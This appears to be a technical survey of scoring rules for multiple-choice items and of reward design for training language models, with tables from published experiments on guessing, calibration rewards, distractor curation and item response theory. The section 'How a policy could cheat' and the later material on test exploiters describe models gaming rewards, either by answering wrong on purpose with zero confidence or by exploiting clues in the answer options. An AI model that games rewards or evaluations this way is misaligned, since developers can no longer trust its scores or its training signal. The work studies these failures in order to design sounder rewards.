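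Elimination scoring dates from a 1956 paper by Coombs, Milholland and Womer. The test-taker lists the options that they think are wrong. In the version without a penalty, the score is the share of distractors on the list, but it drops to 0 if the list includes the correct option. Someone who strikes out *k* of the *n* options at random expects

$$\frac{k}{n-1}\times\frac{n-k}{n}$$

With four options the best choice is to strike out two, which earns 0.33.

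In the version with a penalty, each distractor struck out adds 1/(*n* − 1) to the score, and striking out the correct option subtracts 1. Striking out an option at random therefore changes the score by 0 on average. Striking out an option raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is below 1/*n*. Striking out all but one option gives 1 if the remaining option is correct and −1/(*n* − 1) if it is not, the same as formula scoring.

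Under answer-until-correct, the test-taker tries again after each error, and the score falls with each attempt. On a four-option item, a correct answer on the first, second, third or fourth try earns 1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0 points. Someone who guesses without repeating an option averages 0.5.

### What each scheme pays a guesser

The table shows the highest average score that three kinds of test-taker can get on four-option items with a balanced key. The first knows nothing, the second can only spot a filler option, such as option D of the Moon item, and the third can rule out two distractors.

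| Scheme | Full marks | Knows nothing | Spots one filler option | Rules out two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Formula scoring | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Brier score, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Elimination, no penalty | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Elimination with penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Answer until correct | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Confidence-based marking | 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

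Teachers like elimination scoring and answer-until-correct because they give credit for partial knowledge, but without a penalty, both give a blind guesser a higher expected score than number-right scoring does. Adding options doesn't help much. With ten options, a blind guesser's expected score is 0.10 under number-right scoring, 0.28 under unpenalized elimination, and 0.50 under answer-until-correct. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* leaves these schemes out of its comparison of chance scores because they do not have the examinee mark a single option.

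Since GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the gap between the expected scores for knowing and guessing matters, rather than how high the guessing score is. Under answer-until-correct, that gap is 0.5 on a four-option item, the same as under number-right scoring on a yes-or-no question.

Penalized elimination gives a blind guesser an expected score of 0 and rewards partial knowledge well, but it rewards spotting filler just as much. Striking out the filler option D earns a third of a point, three times as much as under formula scoring or the Brier score. Penalized elimination would therefore suit only items where every distractor takes knowledge to reject.

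### Thirty-one models under other schemes

*Check The Scoreboard* tried these schemes on 31 language models, with 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects, with many more options per question). The prompts explained what the model could answer and how it would be scored. The researchers then compared the ranking of the models under each scheme with their ranking by accuracy. On ARC, the rank correlations were:

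| Change from ordinary number-right scoring | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters | 0.98 |
| Shuffled options | 0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 |
| Formula scoring with abstention | 0.94 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.93 |
| Brier score | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination, with or without penalty | 0.80 |

Confidence-based marking and formula scoring changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. The other schemes changed it more, but some of those changes have little to do with knowledge. For example, Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5% of the ARC questions right but scored 0 when it had to give probabilities. Even a badly calibrated model would score above 0, so its output was probably unusable.

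On SuperGPQA, Command R7B had the lowest accuracy of the 31 models, at 15.3%, but ranked twelfth on the Brier score, at 0.529. Qwen3-80B Thinking had an accuracy of 45.9% but a Brier score of only 0.437. The published scores fit a scale on which certainty in a wrong answer earns 0, so a uniform report over ten options earns 0.55. A weak model that spreads its probabilities widely can then beat a stronger but overconfident one. A proper rule is supposed to have this effect, but on such a scale a designer has to compare each score with 0.55, not 0.

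Answer-until-correct scores agreed best with user preferences on LLM Arena, where people vote on models' answers. On ARC, with the GPT and open-weight models, the rank correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for accuracy. The researchers suggest that users like models that respond well to feedback. A variant in which the model reviewed its own first answer reached 0.89, which supports that explanation.

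This agreement on the order of the models is not evidence that the scheme resists guessing, because a scheme can rank models well while giving each of them half a point for a blind guess. People on LLM Arena also mostly ask questions without answer options, so their votes contain no information about lucky guesses from a list.

Answer-until-correct scores also depend on how well a model handles several rounds of feedback. On SuperGPQA, nine of the 28 models with results scored below 0.5, the expected score for guessing blindly without repeating an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.291, below its ordinary accuracy of 0.364, even though extra tries can only add points to a first answer. The method also used a median of about 46,000 input tokens on that benchmark, compared with 1,600 for number-right scoring.

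### Training a model to state its confidence

For training, the most influential proposal has the model state one answer and one number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call it reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers, analyzes its own uncertainty and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

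$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, reporting a confidence of *q* = *p* maximizes the expected reward, which is then *p*². A correct answer given with certainty earns 1. A blind guess among four options earns 0.0625 on average if its confidence is reported honestly, a quarter of what it would earn under a reward for accuracy alone. The same guess stated with full confidence loses half a point on average. Because the honest blind guess still earns more than 0, which is the reward for a wrong answer with zero confidence, RLCR does not quite meet the standard of giving no reward for blind guesses.

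RLCR also reduces the effect of luck. At a stated confidence of *q*, a right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one. If a policy states 25% confidence, a lucky guess earns 0.5 points more than an unlucky one, compared with 1 point more under a 0/1 correctness reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this benefit in a group where every answer states the same confidence, but Damani and colleagues left the division out.

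They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model often could not be sure of the answer. To measure calibration, they grouped answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. This average, the expected calibration error, is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

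Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other benchmarks, two of them multiple-choice, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness and 0.21 after RLCR. A separate model trained to predict whether the answers were right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07, but required running two large models.

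Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error was still only 0.09, and it wrote fewer than half as many tokens.

In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics, a model trained in the style of RLCR did as well as their abstaining models when errors were not penalized, but scored lower when they were.

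### How a policy could cheat

A policy can game a calibration reward by being wrong on purpose. For example, a policy that picks the wrong option D on the Moon item and states zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) calls this the "calibrated but wrong" shortcut.

Damani and colleagues prove that their reward gives no incentive to do this. For any given answer, honesty about *q* maximizes the expected reward because the Brier score is proper. Among honest reports, the expected reward is *p*², so the answer most likely to be right always pays best. More generally, they consider a reward of *λ* for a correct answer minus some proper loss *S*. Their condition for this reward to favor the likeliest answer is

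$$S(q, 1) - S(q, 0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for all } q$$

where *S*(*q*, 1) is the loss for stating *q* and being right, and *S*(*q*, 0) the loss for stating *q* and being wrong. For the Brier loss the difference is 1 − 2*q*, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic loss, another proper rule, it grows without limit as *q* approaches 0, so no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models do find the exploit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards on the modified HotpotQA questions. The accuracies, by difficulty, were:

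| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier loss gives an honest answer a negative expected reward if its chance of being right is below 50%. The model therefore gave up most often on hard questions, sometimes by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward cut accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on another, so a single test may not reveal the failure.

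"Unknown" with zero confidence is also an abstention. This reward might suit a designer who wants the policy to abstain below 50%, but it carries the same risk of collapse as a large penalty for wrong answers.

Tan and colleagues show that a reward of this kind resists the exploit if it is a weighted average of negative-marking rules, one for each possible confidence threshold. Under each rule, the policy counts as answering when its stated confidence is above the threshold. RLCR gives the rule with threshold *t* a weight of 2(1 − *t*).

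This also explains why RLCR rewards blind guesses, since the average includes thresholds below 25%. On four-option items, a designer could leave out those thresholds. A right answer with stated confidence *q* would then earn 9/16 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one would earn 1/16 − *q*². Any confidence below 25% would count as abstaining and earn 0. Honest answers with a chance *p* above 25% of being right would earn (*p* − 1/4)² on average, and a blind guess would earn nothing. Tan and colleagues did not test such a cutoff, and a policy that always stated a confidence below 25% would stop learning because its reward would always be 0.

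The exploit depends on scoring one chosen answer. If the policy must give a probability for every option and the reward is the Brier score of the whole report, it has no separate answer to get wrong on purpose, and more knowledge always raises its score for honest reporting. *SanSi* (2026) describes a related reward for a model that chooses from a fixed set of options. The reward is based on correctness, minus the probability the model gave the option it picked. On average, the updates then follow the Brier score. Under such a reward, a policy that knows only that C is correct on 40% of the items would learn to pick C 40% of the time, instead of always.

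Letting the policy name several answers is riskier. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to a set of answers, each with its own confidence, and gave a point for every correct answer in the set. The paper used this reward on open-ended tasks such as medical diagnosis. On a four-option item, naming three options at random with a confidence of 25% each would score 0.56 points on average.

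### The cost in accuracy

The proof for RLCR describes the best possible policy, and training may not reach it. Later comparisons found larger losses of accuracy than Damani and colleagues did. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, and Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, both used RLCR as a baseline for their own methods. The table compares it with training on correctness alone:

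| Source | Model | Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics sets | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics sets | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
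| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Six mathematics sets | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Six mathematics sets | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Calibration improved every time. Accuracy usually fell by about two points or less, but it fell by more than seven for the Llama model. Ma and colleagues emphasize a drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but that test has only 30 problems.

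Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers, the update that raises accuracy also raises confidence, which opposes the update that improves calibration. They therefore reward the two parts of the output separately. The reasoning and answer get the ordinary reward for correctness. The confidence is rewarded for being close to a blend of whether this answer was right and the share of answers in the group that were right. This gave 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.13 on the five mathematics sets.

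With this separation, the part of the policy that chooses the answer is again trained with number-right scoring. A blind guess among four options therefore earns 0.25 on average, and a lucky guess gets its full advantage. The policy learns to indicate when it is guessing, but the reward does not discourage it from guessing.

Lee and Lee keep a single reward but have the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. They penalize confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong, and any gap between the two confidences when it is right. With this reward, the Llama model reached 56.7% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.25. The extra penalties mean that the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence below its true chance of being right, so the rule is no longer strictly proper. This bias may be useful in models that tend to be overconfident.

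### Why the update rule matters

Even a proper reward can make a model overconfident if the training update distorts the reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, with the logarithmic score as the reward. Standard GRPO produced a calibration error of 0.29. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduced the error to 0.04, with about the same accuracy.

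To see the cause, suppose an event happens 75% of the time, and half of the answers in a group say 70% while the other half say 80%. The logarithmic score gives the 80% answers 0.13 more when the event happens and the 70% answers 0.41 more when it doesn't. Over many groups these differences nearly cancel, as they should. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so the more frequent outcome has the larger total effect and the policy moves to 80%, then to 90% and beyond.

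*AlphaBet* (2026), a project on forecasting events, found the same distortion with both the Brier and the logarithmic score. In its experiments, the division made the stated probabilities too extreme but left the accuracy of the top choice about the same, so a designer who tracks only accuracy would miss the distortion.

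## Do better distractors or open-ended questions solve the problem?

Balanced placement removes the gain from favoring a letter, but the text of the options can still contain clues to the answer. A designer can try to remove those clues by writing better distractors or drop the options and ask an open question.

### Answering without the question

Researchers look for such clues by deleting the question stem and counting how often a model still picks the correct option. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger showed in 2024 that four open-weight models could beat chance this way. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC questions right from the options alone.

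Those models had to find the clues unaided. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a model to find them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option from the list alone, then tested it on items that were not in its fine-tuning data. The last column shows what it would earn per item under formula scoring, where a blind guess averages 0:

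| Benchmark | Options | Right by chance | Right without the question | Formula score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |

This model learned from an answer key, so its results are a better guide to what a policy could learn in reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 23% before fine-tuning to 41% after. With ten options, the classical penalty for a wrong answer is a ninth of a point, but answering at 41% accuracy would break even only with a penalty of about 0.7 points.

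MMLU-Pro dropped easy MMLU questions and used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to ten. This cut the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 10%, yet accuracy went up slightly when models saw only the options and not the question. Distractors written by a language model probably differ in style from the correct answers, and a trained model can learn the difference.

Cleaning a data set can fail in the same way. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, and prompted models that see only the options do worse on it than on the original. But a model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned to answer from the options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

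### Knowledge or a trick?

Someone who sees only the four options of the Moon item can work out most of the question. Two options are about the Moon's rotation, and the other two mention a side that is hidden or missing, so the question is probably why we see only one side. Choosing C then requires the same knowledge of astronomy as answering the full item.

Balepur and colleagues argue that models often succeed in this way, so success without the question is not always a flaw. They sorted 180 chains of reasoning from three models on ARC by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected options that were false whatever the question, or guessed the missing question and answered it. Among the chains that guessed a question, the guess matched the real one 83% of the time when the answer was right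 and 9% when it was wrong. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers on ARC, but not clearly on MMLU.

Written reasoning may not show how a model chose its answer. The researchers found that GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, but it could also do this if the reasoning were a rationalization. They treat the reasoning as "soft evidence" and cannot rule out that the models had seen the benchmarks before.

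The argument is convincing for tests, where inferring a hidden question takes skill, but less convincing for rewards. A reward given for a choice made without the stem fails the standard for resisting guesses, even if the choice takes knowledge. The skill is also useless to a policy that has no list of options to work from.

Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option did not stop the models from answering. GPT-5 Mini still chose the correct ARC option 48.5% of the time, down from 52.9%. Errors carried no penalty, so abstaining could not improve its score.

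### What the options add to a full question

A model that can manage without the question may still use it when it is there. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, therefore gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks both with and without options. They define exploitation as

$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{open}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{open}}}{n}\right)$$

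where the two *A* terms are the model's accuracies with and without options. The bracket is the score of a model that knows what it knew on the open questions and guesses blindly at the rest.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters reportedly scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Blind guessing among four options can add at most 25 points, so guessing alone cannot explain the gap. OpenAI's o3 had less room to improve because it already got 77.3% right without options.

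Of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them, only about 23% were cases where the model worked out an answer, found it slightly off, and picked the nearest option, which would be fairly harmless. The 2026 conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, mentions other methods, such as working backward from the options and eliminating unlikely ones.

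When the models reasoned before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their open-ended performance. Raman and colleagues used this format only for evaluation, but a developer could use it for training by showing the stem, letting the policy reason, and then showing the options and accepting only a letter. However, a policy that hadn't reached an answer could still guess correctly 1/*n* of the time with *n* options, and models that reason before every reply can reason again after seeing the options.

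They also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", which was the right answer in 1/*n* of the questions. This change shrank reasoning models' lead over other models from 12.6 to 5.3 points when the stem was hidden. Much of that lead must have come from clues in the text of the correct option.

### Distractors that catch the model

Changing a single option can remove a clue. Balepur and colleagues describe an ARC item that asks for the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, without seeing the question because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the correct answer.

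Guo and colleagues automated this kind of repair for training data to reduce spurious rewards, which go to correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. In the earlier formula, more options make a random pick less likely to be right, and stronger distractors reduce *s*, the preference for the right option despite flawed reasoning.

The researchers measured the rate of spurious rewards by having DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the reasoning behind sampled answers, and people checked its verdicts. Increasing the number of options from two to ten cut the rate from 24.1% to 9.5%. If flawed reasoning were equally common with two and ten options and always ended in a random guess, the rate would have fallen to about 5%, so *s* probably accounts for part of the remaining 9.5%. On a set of medical items, stronger distractors cut the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%.

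Those distractors came from a procedure called Iterative Distractor Curation:

1. The model that will be trained answers the item several times. The strength of a distractor is its share of the wrong answers.
2. The program discards distractors that attracted no answers. A second model writes replacements, and the program keeps those that the first model picks at least once.
3. When every place is filled, the second model writes one new distractor at a time. It replaces the weakest one if it proves stronger.
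4. After seven rounds, the program chooses the version with the most working distractors. If several versions tie, it takes the one that the model got right least often.

Suppose a model answers the Moon item eight times and is wrong four times, choosing A three times and B once. The strengths of A, B and D are then 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so D is the first to be replaced. "The Moon rotates once a day, as the Earth does" would be a more tempting option. The whole procedure took about an hour and a half for roughly 10,000 items, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training. Models could also write effective distractors for their own training.

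Selecting for distractors that a model often chooses also selects for ones that are true. In 222 of 5,000 medical questions, the generator at some point proposed the correct answer under another name, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". A separate check caught these, but it rejects only options with exactly the same meaning as the correct answer. It would accept "The Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's rotation until it matched the orbit", which differs in meaning from option C but is an equally good answer. A capable model would choose this option often, so the program would rate it a strong distractor, and the reward would then penalize a correct answer.

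Guo and colleagues trained two models on medical items and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Ordinary RLVR on the original items | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed from every item | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Options removed, unsuitable items dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Items rewritten as open questions by a model | 40.4% | 50.5% |
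| Curated distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The paper emphasizes gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points over the untrained models, but curation added 1.7 and 2.5 points over ordinary RLVR.

It is unclear how stable these smaller gains are. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds, but the averages they list for ordinary RLVR, 39.3% and 48.6%, match the table's figures for the untrained models. In a separate experiment on law questions, also averaged over three runs, curation raised accuracy from 68.3% to 71.1%, but the test set had only about 100 questions, so the difference is about three questions.

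### Does the number of options matter?

Guo and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the effect of the number of options, and that distractor strength matters more. Their own results on a ten-option test support only part of this:

| Training items | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.4% | 46.7% |
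| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Two options, expanded to ten by the model itself | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Ten original options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Weak distractors do harm because the models soon got many questions right on every attempt, and GRPO learns nothing from those questions. But replacing a random distractor with the strongest one improved Llama's score by only 0.8 points, while training on all ten options improved it by 6.2. For Qwen, the gains were 0.3 and 3.4 points.

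Part of the advantage of ten-option training comes from matching the test format. On a two-option test, Llama scored 80.3% after two-option training and 77.0% after ten-option training. Some of this format effect arises because, after two-option training, both models chose A and B too often on ten-option items, even though the correct answers were spread evenly.

With scores corrected for blind guesses, training Qwen2.5-14B on two-option questions raised its score by 8.5 points on a two-option test but by only 0.3 on a ten-option test. Training on ten-option questions raised it by 3.8 points on the two-option test and 5.9 on the ten-option test. New knowledge should help on both tests, so most of what the model learned from two-option questions seems to have been specific to choosing between two options.

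A developer who doesn't know what format people will use the model with can train on questions with different numbers of options. For both Llama and Qwen, training on equal shares of questions with two, four, six, eight and ten options gave average scores within half a point of those from the best single number of options.

### Rewriting the questions

Some laboratories avoid these choices by dropping or converting their multiple-choice data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, built a conversion tool called ReVeL and tested what it does to training. It handles four kinds of item:

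- If the answer is a number, the new question asks for it in a stated unit.
- If the answer is a name or a short term, the tool lists acceptable synonyms.
- If the item makes no sense without its options, the model has to mark each option true or false.
- Other items become open questions, and a language model grades the answers.

Simple rules can therefore grade about 70% to 96% of the items, depending on the benchmark.

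The true-or-false lists still reward guessing. A policy that marks five statements at random gets them all right only one time in 32. But if the original item had one correct option, exactly one statement is true, and a policy that learns this can mark one statement true at random, mark the rest false, and be right one time in five. These lists make up 13% to 50% of the converted benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues converted 20,000 training items in all and used GRPO to train two Qwen models that can process images. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks, each in its original form and as open questions:

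| Training | 3B, choices | 3B, open | 7B, choices | 7B, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 21.3% | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Multiple choice plus other open questions | 41.8% | 21.8% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Converted questions | 40.7% | 28.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice scores and lowered the open-ended scores. This is the most direct evidence that a policy can improve at the format without improving at the subject, a possibility that AlphaMed's multiple-choice benchmarks could not rule out. Training on converted questions raised the open-ended scores by about six points over the untrained models, and by 8.3 and 9.3 points over multiple-choice training.

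Some of that gain may also come from familiarity with the format, because the same tool converted the training and test questions. The smaller model improved most on the open version of EMMA, a science benchmark, from 5.7% to 18.6%. Half of EMMA's converted items are true-or-false lists, a format the model had practiced in training. Adding ordinary open questions to the multiple-choice data also undid the damage to the open scores, without rewriting any questions.

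### What conversion costs

An open-ended question needs a grader that recognizes a correct answer however it is worded. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a language model compares the response with a reference answer. They measured agreement with the true grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On competition mathematics, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference, and multiple-choice grading of the same problems reached 0.26. On science and general-knowledge questions, recent matchers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

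In a check of 600 responses, ReVeL accepted 96.8% of the good answers and 0.3% of the bad ones. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, that gives a *J* of 0.965, which is better than the 0.75 for blind guessing among four options or the 0.9 for guessing among ten.

But those responses came from models that had not trained against the grader. A policy that does might learn to give vague answers, or several answers at once, that a matcher accepts. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that training against a matcher may require a stronger one. With well-shuffled multiple-choice options, the policy at least cannot learn to make lucky guesses more often.

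Converting multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones also loses items. Liu and colleagues found that only 48.9% of a sample of MMLU-Pro questions and 44.1% of the questions in MMMU, a college-level benchmark with images, still made sense without options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single answer, they lost more than half, and the remainder leaned toward science and engineering. A training set filtered this way would contain less law or history.

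Converting questions to open-ended form also removes the contrast between the correct answer and its distractors, which Guo and colleagues consider a valuable training signal. Their curated items beat all three kinds of conversion on average, by at least 1.7 points for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama, but four of the five benchmarks were multiple-choice. On the fifth, which they treat as short-answer, curation did better than conversion for Qwen and worse for Llama. According to the summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents its actual mistake, so the contrast may carry less information than it seems to.

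Curation and ReVeL each did best on tests in the format used for training, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. If people will use the model without a list of options, the scores on open-ended questions matter more, and those scores favor ReVeL.

### Turning open tasks into choices

Tasks such as creative writing have no reference answer to match. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turn such tasks into multiple choice to make the reward verifiable. Their method, VMR-RLVR, shows the policy a prompt and two responses in random order. The policy earns 1 for picking the response that people or a model had preferred, and 0 otherwise. This trains the policy to judge responses, in the hope that its writing also improves.

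On seven open-ended benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 32.7 before training, 37.5 after training with a reward model and 40.8 after training with VMR-RLVR. For a model without built-in reasoning, VMR-RLVR beat reward-model training by only half a point. Training on the multiple-choice tasks alone made responses much shorter, so Zhang and colleagues also included in VMR-RLVR a small set of ordinary prompts scored by a reward model.

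A blind guess between two responses earns 0.5, the most that any multiple-choice format pays. *J* is therefore 0.5 at best, and wrong preference labels lower it. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, sound judgment earns 1 − *e* while a blind guess still earns 0.5, so

$$J = \frac{1}{2} - e$$

*J* falls to 0.3 when a fifth of the labels are wrong. The researchers removed pairs that the model judged correctly more than 85% of the time, but this filter keeps pairs on which the model can only guess, because its accuracy on those averages 50%.

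A policy can also guess by following a rule. If the preferred response is the longer one in 60% of pairs, always choosing the longer one earns an average reward of 0.60. The trained model's own responses were about as long as those from reward-model training, but this does not show how it chose between the two responses in each pair.

The main experiments always use two candidates, so they cannot show how much of the possible gain is lost to guessing. Showing four candidates would lower the blind reward to 0.25. Keeping two candidates and rewarding the model only when it chooses correctly in both orders, as in J1, would also lower it to 0.25, although always choosing the longer response would still earn 0.60.

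## Can item response theory separate knowledge from guessing?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's properties together. The data are a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) in each cell. The pattern of right and wrong answers can be used to try to estimate how much of a score comes from knowledge. This avoids rewriting the items, which takes work and can change what they test.

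### The three-parameter model

The simplest IRT model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, puts test-takers and items on one scale. A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The two-parameter model also lets items differ in how sharply that chance rises with ability. In both models a test-taker of very low ability almost never succeeds, which cannot be right for a four-option item. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) credits Birnbaum with adding a third parameter in 1968:

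$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

- *P* is the probability of a correct answer.
- *θ* is the test-taker's ability, usually scaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- *b* is the item's difficulty. When *θ* equals *b*, the chance of success is halfway between *c* and 1.
- *a* is the item's discrimination. The larger it is, the more sharply the item separates test-takers just below *b* from those just above.
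- *c* is the guessing parameter, the chance of success for someone who finds the item far too hard.

One way to read the formula is that the test-taker knows the answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-a(\theta-b)})$ and otherwise guesses, with a success rate of *c*. For an item with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25, this gives:

| Ability | Knows the answer | Answers correctly | Correct answers that reflect knowledge |
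|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 34% | 35% |
| −1 | 27% | 45% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 63% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 80% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 91% | 97% |

At an ability of −2, nearly two-thirds of correct answers are lucky guesses. But this assumes, as formula scoring does, that people either know an answer or guess. The same curve could arise in other ways, so a good fit does not show that the assumption is true.

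### What guessing costs a measurement

Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows down an ability estimate. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Without guessing, an item's information is $a^2P(1-P)$. For the three-parameter model, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give it as

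$$I = \frac{a^2\,(P-c)^2\,(1-P)}{(1-c)^2\,P}$$

For the item in the table, guessing lowers the information from 0.25 to 0.15 at *θ* = *b*, and from 0.105 to 0.028 at *θ* = −2. To reach a standard error of 0.3 for someone of ability 0, an examiner would need 45 such items without guessing and 75 with it. For someone of ability −2, the examiner would need 106 items without guessing and 402 with it.

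Guessing also changes how much a correct answer should count. In the Rasch model every correct answer has the same weight, so the ability estimate ranks people just as the number right does. In the two-parameter model the weight is *a*. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) derives the best weight under the three-parameter model, in agreement with Birnbaum:

$$a\,\frac{P-c}{P(1-c)}$$

On the know-or-guess reading, this weight is *a* times the share of correct answers that reflect knowledge (the last column of the table). A correct answer to this item gets a weight of 0.35 at an ability of −2 and 0.97 at an ability of 2. The three-parameter model therefore discounts lucky guesses on average, provided *c* is right.

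### Why *c* is rarely one over the number of options

Random guessing among four options would give a *c* of 0.25, but fitted values often differ. Many people who know little astronomy believe that the Moon does not rotate and would choose option A on the Moon item, so the group as a whole would be right less than a quarter of the time. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, note that *c* can fall below chance when a distractor attracts models. If everyone can reject the filler option D and nobody is drawn to A, *c* rises to a third.

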